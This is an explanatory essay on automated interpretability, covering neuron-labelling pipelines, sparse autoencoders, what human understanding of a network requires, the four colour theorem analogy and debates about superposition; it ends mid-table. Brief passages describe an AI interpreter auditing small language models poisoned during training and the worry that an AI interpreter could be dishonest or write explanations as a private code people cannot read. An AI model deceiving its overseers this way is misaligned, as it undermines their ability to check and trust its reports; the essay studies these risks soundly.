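# Whether automated interpretability still gives humans understanding of neural networks

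## What does automated interpretability do, and what reaches people?

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to produce, test or score explanations of a neural network. It is part of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks produce their behaviour, and it developed because people could not do that work by hand fast enough. The network being explained is the target network, and the AI system that explains it, whether by labelling parts, running experiments or answering questions, is the AI interpreter. In the best-known early work, a large language model explained a small one. AI interpreters have since taken over more steps of the work, and there is now a dispute over whether the result should be an account that people can follow or a checked claim that they can rely on without following it.

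### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network takes numbers that represent a text or an image and passes them through a series of layers to produce other numbers. In a language model, these outputs are probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer contains many simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as turning negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

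Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but don't choose the weights, and in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms that training produces. These mechanisms can be strange. For example, a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) did it with Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

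There are also far too many weights for a person to read. Willison (2026) gives 2.4 trillion for Qwen 3.8 Max and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, both of which anyone can download. Reading Qwen's at one weight a second would take about 76,000 years. It would also teach the reader little, because what a single weight does depends on the activations that reach it and on everything that happens afterwards.

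Early researchers found some neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network may represent more properties than it has neurons by making them share. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is still a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, researchers have largely moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, often as a pattern across many neurons. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict that the property is present, and that raising or suppressing that activation change what the network does. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that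 together carry out some computation. A mechanistic explanation is an account of how a network's internal parts produce a behaviour.

Since autumn 2026 there has been evidence that AI models can read some of a network's behaviour off its weights, which qualifies the claim that nobody can. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the raw weights of four small game-playing networks. Each model named the right game 12 times out of 12, and both fell to chance when the experimenters shuffled the weights. Most of this success came from the input layer, which records where objects appear on the board. A person can see the same thing in a simple heatmap. On three games the team had invented, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed how the game works.

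Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found something similar with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Opus 5.5's arithmetic at the edges of the network was accurate enough for it to infer that one classifier had received only about three training updates. But it mistook a 99.57%-accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs, and labelled an output "frog" when that output's strongest input feature fires most on trees. Qwen 3.8 Max is about nineteen million times larger than these networks.

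### Explain, simulate, score

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published a procedure on which much later work builds, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI explained in its announcement that people had been inspecting neurons by hand, which would never work for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. So the team had GPT-4 inspect all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model.

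*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes the steps. Researchers run the target network on 50,000 pieces of text and record each neuron's activation at each token. For a given neuron, they keep the 20 pieces that activate it most strongly. GPT-4 receives such text with the activations marked and writes a short phrase, called the explanation, about what the neuron responds to. Another GPT-4 call, the simulator, receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The researchers then compare these predictions with the real values. If the explanation is good, the predictions should be close.

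The score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those a simulator predicts from the explanation. In an invented example, the text is "the doctor and nurse waited", and the neuron's real activations on the five words are 0, 8, 0, 6 and 1. GPT-4 has explained the neuron as "words for medical staff", and from that phrase the simulator predicts 1, 7, 0, 7 and 0. Both lists average 3. Subtracting the average from each value gives −3, 5, −3, 3 and −2 for the real list and −2, 4, −3, 4 and −3 for the simulated one. Multiplying these deviations pair by pair and adding the results gives 6 + 20 + 9 + 12 + 6 = 53. The squared deviations add up to 56 for the real list and 54 for the simulated one. The correlation is 53 divided by the square root of 56 × 54, or about 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 would be no linear relation.

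That number shows that the phrase carries information about when the neuron fires, because the simulator located the neuron's activity using only the phrase and the text.

A high score does not show that the simulator predicted the activation strengths well or that the explanation is correct. A simulator that writes 1 for "doctor" and "nurse" and 0 for everything else scores 0.98, higher than the simulator that estimated the strengths, because correlation ignores scale and most of the pattern lies in where the neuron is on or off. If the neuron really responds to words for people of any kind, the explanation "words for medical staff" is wrong, but it still scores 0.96 on this sentence. Only a text that mentions someone outside medicine, such as a plumber, would expose the mistake. The score therefore depends heavily on which texts go into the scoring. Neurons fire rarely, and purely random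 text often fails to activate them, so Bills and colleagues also report scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

The correlation also doesn't show why the neuron responds as it does or what the rest of the network does with the result. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital, or it might be counting sentences, and the explanation "full stops" fits both. OpenAI adds that because the explanation only describes a correlation, even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on text unlike the text used to produce it.

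Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones as the network runs and measures how much the network's predictions change. The score is 1 minus the ratio of that change to the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average activation. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that disturbs the network as much as the average does scores 0. The test takes a lot of compute, so the team relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

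Later checks were less favorable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4's own scoring rated as best explained, treating each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires. The predictions of firing were right 64% of the time and included half of the actual firings. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons play a causal role for the concepts in their explanations. The other neurons' explanations had scored lower, and only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had reached a score of 0.8.

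In this procedure GPT-4 both writes the explanation and, as the simulator, uses it. Bills and colleagues worried that an explanation might work as a private code that the simulator could use but people couldn't understand. They therefore checked whether people also preferred the explanations with high scores, and people did. This result makes a private code less likely, but it is weaker evidence that a person could use the explanation to predict anything, because the check measured only people's preferences.

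### From thousands of neurons to millions of features

Labelling became a much bigger job when researchers turned from neurons to features. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as combinations of a few items from a very large dictionary. These items, called latents, are candidate features, and they start out unlabelled. One dictionary for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, has about 131,000 latents, and the count across layers and models runs into the millions.

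Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for interpreting latents. For each latent, a language model sees 40 short passages on which the latent is active and writes an interpretation. Interpreting a million latents this way costs $200. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 83,000 hours, or some forty working years, so doing the first pass by hand is impractical.

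Paulo and colleagues also replaced the score. A latent is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant passages, so they judged that an interpretation should above all distinguish active passages from inactive ones. In their detection test, a model receives the interpretation and a handful of sentences and picks those that activate the latent. In their fuzzing test, certain words in the sentences are highlighted, and the model judges whether the highlighting is correct. A label that names the right word but misses the context tends to do better at fuzzing than at detection, so running both tests helps expose such labels. For latents that are easier to describe by their effects, they added intervention scoring, which measures how well the interpretation fits the text the target network produces when the latent is turned up. One such latent pushed the network towards words about reputation, though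 its inputs had no simple description.

In these pipelines, people still decide the steps in advance. MAIA, a system from MIT, leaves some of those decisions to a vision-language model. The model gets a question, such as what a neuron in an image network responds to, and tools to fetch the images that activate the neuron most, generate new ones from a description, or edit existing ones. It looks at each result, chooses the next experiment and keeps a log. If a neuron fires on dogs in snow, such an agent can remove the snow and check whether the neuron still fires. Looking at the top-activating images alone would not settle this. Other researchers have trained models to answer plain-language questions about a target network's activations directly.

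Automated interpretability removes the limit on how many explanations can be written, but people can still read only so many. Reading a million one-line labels at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, not counting the time needed to compare them or work out how they combine into a circuit. A person or an automated system therefore has to select and condense the explanations, and what people understand in the end depends on how this is done.

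### Four things that may reach a person

Automated interpretability can produce four different things, and one small case includes them all. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write, weight by weight, a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. They then asked Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate the network's weights back into Python without running the network. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

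The full explanation is the program together with its correspondence to the weights. Anyone who reads Python can follow the program line by line and work out what the network would do in a position nobody has tried.

A summary of the program is shorter. In the first layer, two units compute the ball's direction and four compute where it will come down, and the second layer moves the paddle to that spot. The bricks play no part. A reader can answer quite a few new questions from this summary, such as whether the network will aim for the last brick (it won't), but has to trust that whoever condensed the program left out nothing important.

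A verdict is a conclusion without its grounds, such as "this network plays Breakout". In the same team's audit of small language models, Astra used the raw weights to pick out a model poisoned during training in 10 out of 10 runs, and one poisoned by later training in 7 out of 10. It never found the trigger, the input that sets off the bad behaviour, or described the behaviour. A person who received this verdict would know which model to avoid but not what was wrong with it.

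The last product is a certificate, which is a precisely stated claim that a fixed procedure has checked. Here the claim would be "this program and this network choose the same move in all 49,189 states on this list". Anyone can rerun the comparison, and can accept the claim without reading the program. The certificate covers only the states on the list, and it does not explain why the moves agree.

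Verdicts and certificates can look alike, since each is a sentence with no explanation attached. A person accepts a verdict on the AI interpreter's authority, perhaps reassured by its record on cases where the answer was known. The claim in a certificate holds even if the AI interpreter is dishonest or wrong about everything else, as long as the checking procedure is sound and the claim means what people think it means.

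The Breakout network is easier to explain than most. Astra made only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero, following a plan it had described beforehand, whereas ordinary training makes nearly all weights nonzero. A full explanation of a large language model, if anyone had one, might be far too long to read. Barez and colleagues warn that even today's automated pipelines may produce analyses that people find hard to inspect and verify.

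The dispute is over which of these products is worth having. On one view, interpretability succeeds only when people have the full explanation, or a summary good enough for them to explain the network's behaviour and answer new questions about it without going back to the AI. On the other, a certificate is enough, and requiring readable explanations excludes true claims about a network when the grounds for them are too long or too alien for a human reader. Few writers hold a pure form of either view. Barez and colleagues recommend a workflow between the two, in which AI systems extract features, draft explanations and run the routine checks, while people set the scope, audit a sample, investigate failures and make the decisions. People then get full explanations of the sample and a summary of everything else.

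OpenAI's 2023 announcement already included both aims. OpenAI hoped that better explanations would uncover "interesting qualitative understanding" of what models compute, and it also hoped to detect safety problems before and after deployment. A reliable verdict is enough for detection, but understanding requires much more. Sharkey and colleagues count a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms can be used to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it. They have human abilities in mind when they explain why this matters, but their definition doesn't specify who or what must have the knowledge.

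## What does it take for a person to understand a network?

The knowledge that Sharkey and colleagues ask for could be in a person's head, a document or another AI system. To understand a network, a person must themselves be able to explain its behaviour and answer new questions about it without asking the AI. People can know a lot about a network and still be unable to do this, because knowing that something is true is different from understanding why.

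### Knowing what a circuit does and knowing when it fails

Suppose a small circuit reads a list of numbers and outputs one number. An AI interpreter tries it on ten thousand lists of prices and tells Nadia, "This circuit returns the largest number in the list." Nadia can now use the circuit and predict its output correctly nearly every time.

Tom knows how the circuit works. It keeps a running value that starts at 0. For each number in the list, the circuit subtracts the running value from the number, replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, and adds the result to the running value. On the list 3, 8, 5, the running value goes from 0 to 3 and then to 8, where it stays because 5 minus 8 is negative. After the last number, the circuit outputs the running value.

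Tom can therefore say when the circuit will fail. If the list is the temperatures −5, −2 and −9, for example, every subtraction gives a negative result, so the running value stays at 0 and the circuit outputs 0, which isn't in the list. Nadia would have predicted −2. The circuit fails in the same way on every list that contains only negative numbers, and on no other list. So what the AI interpreter told Nadia is false as a claim about all lists. She knows only that the circuit returns the largest number on lists like those in the test.

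Tom can also say what a changed circuit would do. If the running value started at 10, the circuit would fail on every list whose largest number is below 10. If someone removed the step that replaces negative results with 0, each number would overwrite the one before it, and the circuit would output the last number in the list. Starting the running value at the first number in the list would repair the original circuit.

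The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding in terms of abilities like Tom's. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she argues that someone who understands why a thing is so grasps how the reason leads to the result. They can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the result from the reason, or the reason from the result, and do the same in a similar case where the details differ. Saying what would change the outcome requires the same grasp, since it means altering the reason and working out the new result.

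A third person, Leo, has heard that the circuit outputs 0 on all-negative lists because its running value starts at 0. This is correct, but he doesn't know what the running value does, so he can't say what would happen if it started at 10. He is like a boy in an example by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, which Boyd (2017) quotes in *Testifying Understanding*. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has the right cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard thinks he could hardly understand why the house burned down.

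Some philosophers would describe Leo differently. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, sets out the traditional view that a person who knows an eclipse occurred needs only to learn its causes to understand why it occurred. On that view, Leo only lacks some facts. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that ordinary speech separates knowing why from understanding why. The boy could naturally say that he knows the wiring was the cause but doesn't really know why the house burned down, or that he understands why it burned down but doesn't get how the fire started. These points are reasonable, but however we describe Leo, he can't answer the question about starting at 10, which is what matters to someone who has to predict or repair a network.

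Understanding a whole network is a matter of degree. Hazlett points out that a person who understands why an event occurred understands the event more fully. Something similar should hold for networks. Tom understands one circuit and perhaps nothing about the language model around it. Which further questions he should be able to answer depends on what he wants to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. It proposes choosing between divisions by how well each supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Someone trying to detect deception may need a different division from someone trying to control outputs. So it makes little sense to ask whether someone understands a network without saying which questions they should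 be able to answer.

### Can an explainer pass understanding on?

To give people understanding, an AI interpreter has to communicate it, usually in words. Philosophers call learning from what others say testimony, and they disagree about whether it can pass on understanding as it does knowledge. According to Malfatti's *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (2020), the standard view is that it can't. Linda Zagzebski, whom Boyd quotes, thinks understanding can be passed on only indirectly, when a good teacher recreates the conditions that produce it and hopes that the student will acquire it.

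Hills's account gives one reason for this pessimism. If understanding requires a set of abilities, and people acquire abilities through practice, then hearing an explanation isn't enough. Tom can tell Leo every fact about the circuit, but Leo still has to put the facts together and get used to working with them.

Boyd thinks this holds only for difficult things, and that difficulty depends partly on the listener. In Boyd's example, a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which gives a strong batter a free trip to first base. A newcomer may need a lot of background to make sense of this, while an experienced fan who missed the start of the inning might only need to hear who was batting. Similarly, a programmer who hears that the circuit is "a running maximum that starts at zero" needs only those seven words to get everything Tom has. In automated interpretability, the same label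 or summary can therefore give one reader understanding and another only a conclusion.

Hazlett questions whether understanding consists of abilities. On his view, Tom can say what a starting value of 10 would do because he understands the circuit, so the ability is a result of the understanding. Hazlett also argues that people can gain an ability without practice, and his example is the chef Jacques Pépin's trick for testing whether meat is done. If you touch your thumb with your index finger, the muscle below the thumb feels like rare meat, and adding the other fingers one by one gives medium rare, medium and well done. Anyone who hears this can use it the first time. But the ability is narrow, because Pépin supplies all four answers in advance. Tom can deal with changes to the circuit that nobody has described to him, and the example doesn't show that words alone could teach someone to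 do this.

Another argument for pessimism is that understanding is an intellectual achievement, and taking someone's word for something is not. But some understanding takes no effort. A person who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it understands at once what happened. Learning from testimony can also be hard work, Hazlett adds, because the listener needs the concepts to grasp the claim, and has to work out what the speaker means and judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere.

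Readers of an AI interpreter's reports have to do all of that work themselves. Someone who doesn't know what a latent or a layer is can read that "a latent in layer 20 suppresses refusals" and believe that the sentence is true without being able to believe the claim it expresses. Hazlett mentions this distinction only in a footnote, but it means that a reader can accept a report about a network without gaining even the knowledge in it.

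More broadly, Hazlett complains that pessimists have too simple a picture of testimony, in which a speaker states a fact and the listener believes it. People also explain things using comparisons and analogies, and the listener can ask questions and object. An AI interpreter that answers follow-up questions can explain things this way too. Zagzebski would presumably say that it recreates the conditions for understanding, whereas Hazlett would say that it shares understanding. Who is right doesn't matter much in practice, because both allow that a good explanation can leave the listener able to do what Tom does. One can test whether a particular explanation has done so for a particular person.

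### Testing a person's understanding

Feeling that one has understood is a poor test of understanding. Hazlett treats the "a-ha" moment as a result of making sense of a puzzle, and notes that easy understanding generally comes without it. People can also have the feeling without understanding, since the wrong label in the earlier example, "words for medical staff", may feel as satisfying as the right one.

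A better test is to have people predict what the network will do. Explanation utility is the gain in their accuracy once they have an explanation:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

Suppose researchers show people 200 new inputs and ask which of two outputs the network will give for each. Without an explanation, people get 110 right, or 55%, which is little better than guessing. A similar group that has studied the explanation gets 160 right, or 80%. The explanation utility is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. An explanation that misleads people can have a negative utility. This measure is similar to the simulator score of Bills and colleagues, except that a person makes the predictions and the accuracy people reach without the explanation is subtracted.

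The number depends heavily on which inputs the researchers choose. If they use lists of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive, only one list in 1,024 will be entirely negative. Nadia, who always predicts the largest number, will then be right 99.9% of the time. Tom, who knows the mechanism, will always be right, but he will score only 0.001 higher. If half the lists were entirely negative, Nadia would be right half the time and the difference would be 0.5. A good test therefore needs many questions that someone who knows only what the network usually does would get wrong.

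A test of understanding also needs questions about altered networks, such as what the circuit would do if its running value started at 10. Williams and colleagues say a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they support intervention, since knowing which parts produce a behaviour shows how one might change it. Predictions about the unaltered network don't test whether a person knows how to change its behaviour.

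People have to take the test without consulting the AI interpreter. Suppose it can answer 95% of the questions correctly. If both groups may consult it, both will score about 95%, and the explanation utility will be near 0 even if the explanation taught people a lot. If only the group with the explanation may consult it, the utility will be 0.40 even if nobody in that group has read the explanation. In both cases, the score reflects the AI interpreter's accuracy. People can use pen, paper and notes as long as the questions are new. Otherwise, they could look up the answers in a long enough table of past outputs without understanding the network.

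People normally work with tools, so it is reasonable to test the person and the AI together if all that matters is getting right answers. But the pair's score doesn't show whether the person would notice when the AI was wrong. To notice, the person needs their own answer to compare with the AI's, and only a test without the AI shows how often they have one.

### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians met a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, with help from a graduate student, John Koch, used a computer to help prove a result that nobody could check by hand from beginning to end. This was the four colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Francis Guthrie had posed the problem in 1852. Alfred Kempe offered a solution in 1879, and nobody noticed that it was wrong for about ten years, as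 Gonthier recounts in *Formal Proof*.

Their proof supposes that some map needs five colours and takes the smallest such map. It uses a list of arrangements of regions, called configurations, chosen so that this map must contain at least one. Each configuration is reducible, which means that any map containing it can shrink to a smaller map, and that if four colours are enough for the smaller map, they are enough for the original. Four colours are enough for the smaller map, because the original is the smallest that needs five. They are therefore enough for the original too, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

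Kempe thought four cases were enough to prove the four-color theorem. Appel and Haken needed 1,834 configurations, and a program had to check each one (Cook, 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*). The work took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody could check the proof without a computer, and that a short proof might not exist.

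Quanta Magazine quotes Don Albers, who expected a great ovation when Haken announced the proof at a conference but heard polite applause. People distrusted the hand calculations as well as the computer. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) relays Appel's account of an early talk at Berkeley, where listeners over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

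In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument, a traditional proof convinces people, can be written out in formal steps, and is surveyable, which means roughly that a person can look it over and verify it. The four colour proof is not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians have to trust the machine based on experience of how such machines behave, much as a scientist trusts a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly by experiment, and that they could be wrong about it as experimenters can be.

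Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A complicated proof by a good mathematician would still be a proof in the ordinary sense even if Teller couldn't follow it. He saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently just because no mathematician could follow it. Doubts about whether the computer's proof is correct don't make it a new kind of proof.

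Teller seems right about the word "proof", but his reply leaves out what mathematicians gain from a proof that none of them can follow. They gain at least good grounds for belief. The logician Dag Prawitz, whose view Secco and Pereira also discuss, agrees with Tymoczko that these grounds are partly empirical. He adds that a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. So a person can have excellent reason to believe a result while understanding very little of it.

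Secco and Pereira also complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" both for checking every step and for taking in the whole proof at a glance. They suggest separating local surveyability, the ability to check the steps, from global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are enough. No one person can check every step of the four colour proof, but many people can survey it globally, since they can follow the outline and see why checking 1,834 configurations is enough.

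Someone who accepts a certificate about a neural network may likewise understand why the checking procedure is enough without being able to follow everything it checked. The network's own calculations present a different difficulty. A person could check every one of them and might still have no idea why the network answers as it does.

The mathematician William Thurston thought that those who disliked the 1976 proof were asking for understanding, though this is not obvious. In a passage that jasonhong quoted on the forum Hacker News, he says the controversy came from a continuing desire for human understanding and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. The Berkeley audience suggests that there was real doubt as well. That doubt has since gone, partly because a computer checked a fully formal version of the proof in 2005. But there is still no proof that lets a reader see why four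 colours are always enough, and Thurston's reading explains why people still want one.

In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that a more intelligible and convincing proof of the four-colour theorem would require more use of the computer. He wanted a single run of a program, a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes", and a proof-checking program to check that proof. This would make the result more convincing, but it would make the proof more intelligible only in the sense that people could see why to trust the program. They would know no more than before about why maps never need a fifth colour.

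Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has used the four-colour theorem to explain his unease about automated interpretability. The comparison illustrates the gap between trust and understanding well, but the theorem will never change, so a person can use it to colour maps without understanding why it is true. Someone who has only a verified claim about a network may need to know what the network will do on inputs the claim doesn't cover, or after further training, and knowing why the claim was true helps with that.

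### One person or many

Tymoczko complained that no single person could check the proof in a lifetime. A large group might be able to check every step if each member took a small part, but each would have to take the others' word for the rest. The philosopher John Hardwig found this kind of dependence throughout expert knowledge. In many areas of mathematics, proofs have become longer and harder for any one person to deal with, as Aaronson notes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*.

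One person may also understand something without being able to share that understanding. When Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, other mathematicians struggled to follow his four papers. Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word* quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who wanted the ideas to exist in somebody else's mind too. Even if Mochizuki understood his proof perfectly, that did little for other mathematicians, who couldn't question it or build on it.

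The difficulty in understanding a network is often combining what different people know. Suppose the circuit Tom studied gets its numbers from an earlier part of the network, which drops minus signs. Priya has studied that part and knows this, but Tom doesn't. For the list −5, −2, −9, Tom predicts an output of 0. Priya knows that the circuit will receive 5, 2 and 9, but not what it does with them. Their research group has all the information it needs to predict the correct output, 9, but can't do so until Tom and Priya talk to each other.

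Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models do and what "we understand" about how they do it. For a large model, "we" can hardly mean each researcher, since nobody could master all the parts. It could mean a community whose members each understand some part and can combine what they know. Researchers could test such a community much as they would test one person, by giving it new questions and letting its members talk to each other but not to the AI. If the community had relied on an AI system to combine its members' knowledge, it would fail this test even though every member understood their own part.

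A community can also lose its understanding when people change jobs or retire. Their written explanations will remain, but if Zagzebski is right, the next researchers won't understand the network until they have worked through those explanations and can answer new questions themselves.

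## Are there explanations small enough for a person to grasp?

Researchers can work through an explanation only if it is short enough to finish and uses terms they can follow. Nobody knows whether a large network has an explanation like that. If every faithful explanation (one that matches what the network computes) is too long or too strange for people to follow, then human understanding is impossible, and verified claims may be the best people can get. If short, faithful explanations do exist, people who settle for verified claims are giving up understanding they could have had.

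### How far a network can be compressed

Tom's circuit has a short, faithful explanation, "a running maximum that starts at zero", but some computations don't. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 yes-or-no answers chosen by tossing a coin. The answers take 1,000 digits to write as ones and zeros, so there are 2^1000 possible lists. Fewer than 2^991 strings have 990 digits or fewer, and each string can describe only one list. So fewer than one list in 512 has a description that saves at least ten digits. For almost every such network, the shortest faithful explanation is about as long as the list.

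Trained networks also get many answers right on inputs that weren't in their training data, which memorization alone can't explain. They must have learned regularities, and regularities can be described briefly, so there is good reason to expect some compression. But the compressed description could still be far too long for a person to grasp. A network's weights are already a compressed description of its behaviour, much shorter than a list of its answers to every possible text, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights.

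In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi say that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is, roughly, the conjecture that people can understand these explanations. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true. The field aims at understanding, so researchers could correctly extract every explanation in a network and still fail if people couldn't understand them.

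This argument shows that the field needs the principle, but gives no reason to think it is true. And someone who only wants certificates doesn't need the principle, since a machine can check a claim even if nobody understands the reasons behind it.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott take the opposing view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can reduce a large AI model to a mechanism simple enough for a person to grasp, because they regard such models as complex systems, whose behaviour comes from a great many interacting parts. They would rather researchers worked from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns in the network, somewhat as weather forecasters talk about pressure and fronts without following single air molecules.

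Weather is a more hopeful comparison than it first looks, because it shows that a complex system can have short explanations that people can grasp, such as a front. But high-level explanations tend to fail in unusual cases, as "returns the largest number" fails on lists of negative numbers. Those cases matter a great deal to anyone worried about safety.

This kind of pessimism was common among interpretability researchers too. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball quotes Chris Olah's worry that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The pessimism came largely from what researchers had seen in single neurons.

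### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 Google image-recognition model, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like that, a list of what each one responds to explains very little.

If superposition is the cause, the network spreads each concept over several neurons and lets the concepts overlap, so it can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. On a plot with neuron A's activation on the horizontal axis and neuron B's on the vertical axis, the five concepts could be evenly spaced directions, like spokes on a wheel. "Apple" would be A at 1 and B at 0, "dog" would be A at 0.31 and B at 0.95, and "heart" would be A at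 0.31 and B at −0.95. Neuron A would then respond to three unrelated concepts: apples, dogs and hearts.

The scheme works as long as one concept appears at a time. If "dog" and "heart" appear together, their activations add up to 0.62 for A and 0 for B, which looks like a weak "apple". A network can therefore use superposition only for concepts that rarely occur together. The order of the five concepts around the wheel is also arbitrary. All 12 possible orders work equally well, so we can't infer anything about apples or dogs from their being next to each other.

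*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. For example, a network might represent only two concepts with two neurons, A and B. If one concept raises the activation of both neurons and the other raises A but lowers B, neuron A responds to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

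The cause matters because it determines what people have to study. If superposition is common, researchers must first untangle the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and they then explain the autoencoder's approximation rather than the network itself. Some evidence emerged in early 2026 that this step might be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly.

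### Cammarata's case

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that rejects superposition as the main explanation. He had helped propose superposition and had started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons. He claims, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are mostly legible and that researchers misread the evidence that convinced them otherwise.

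Cammarata begins with the cat and car neuron. Both a cat's face and the front of a car contain a V shape. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. These responses are evidence that "V shape" is more than a clever redescription of "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to pool tables. But the new description is incomplete too. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Someone who has only heard "V shape" may not know whether a plain letter V would activate the neuron.

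Cammarata also retracts the example that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, and later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit that shows a feature being spread out and recovered this way.

Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are a stronger part of the case, since they could have contradicted him. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it on the same data with newer architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, he says, neurons became coarser, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger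 network had separate neurons for particular cars. If superposition were the rule, the small versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

Cammarata usually explains the remaining odd mixtures as recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and it can then generalize from those in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last items look unrelated to anyone who hasn't seen the one in between.

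Recursive generalization would help people understand neurons, because a chain of related meanings is easier to remember than an arbitrary list. It would help less with prediction. A person who knows that the neuron detects "iy" and "diy" might never guess "do it yourself", and might guess several plausible related meanings that the neuron doesn't detect. The tests of understanding described earlier require predicting a neuron's behaviour, which is harder than making sense of it afterwards.

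### Three percentages

The figures that drew the most attention look like a sudden jump in how much of a network people can read. The 1.7% and 90% in the table are Cammarata's, and the 70% comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

| Figure | Network and sample | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Neurons interpretable by the OpenAI project's most generous measure |
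| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, a random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons with just one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots |

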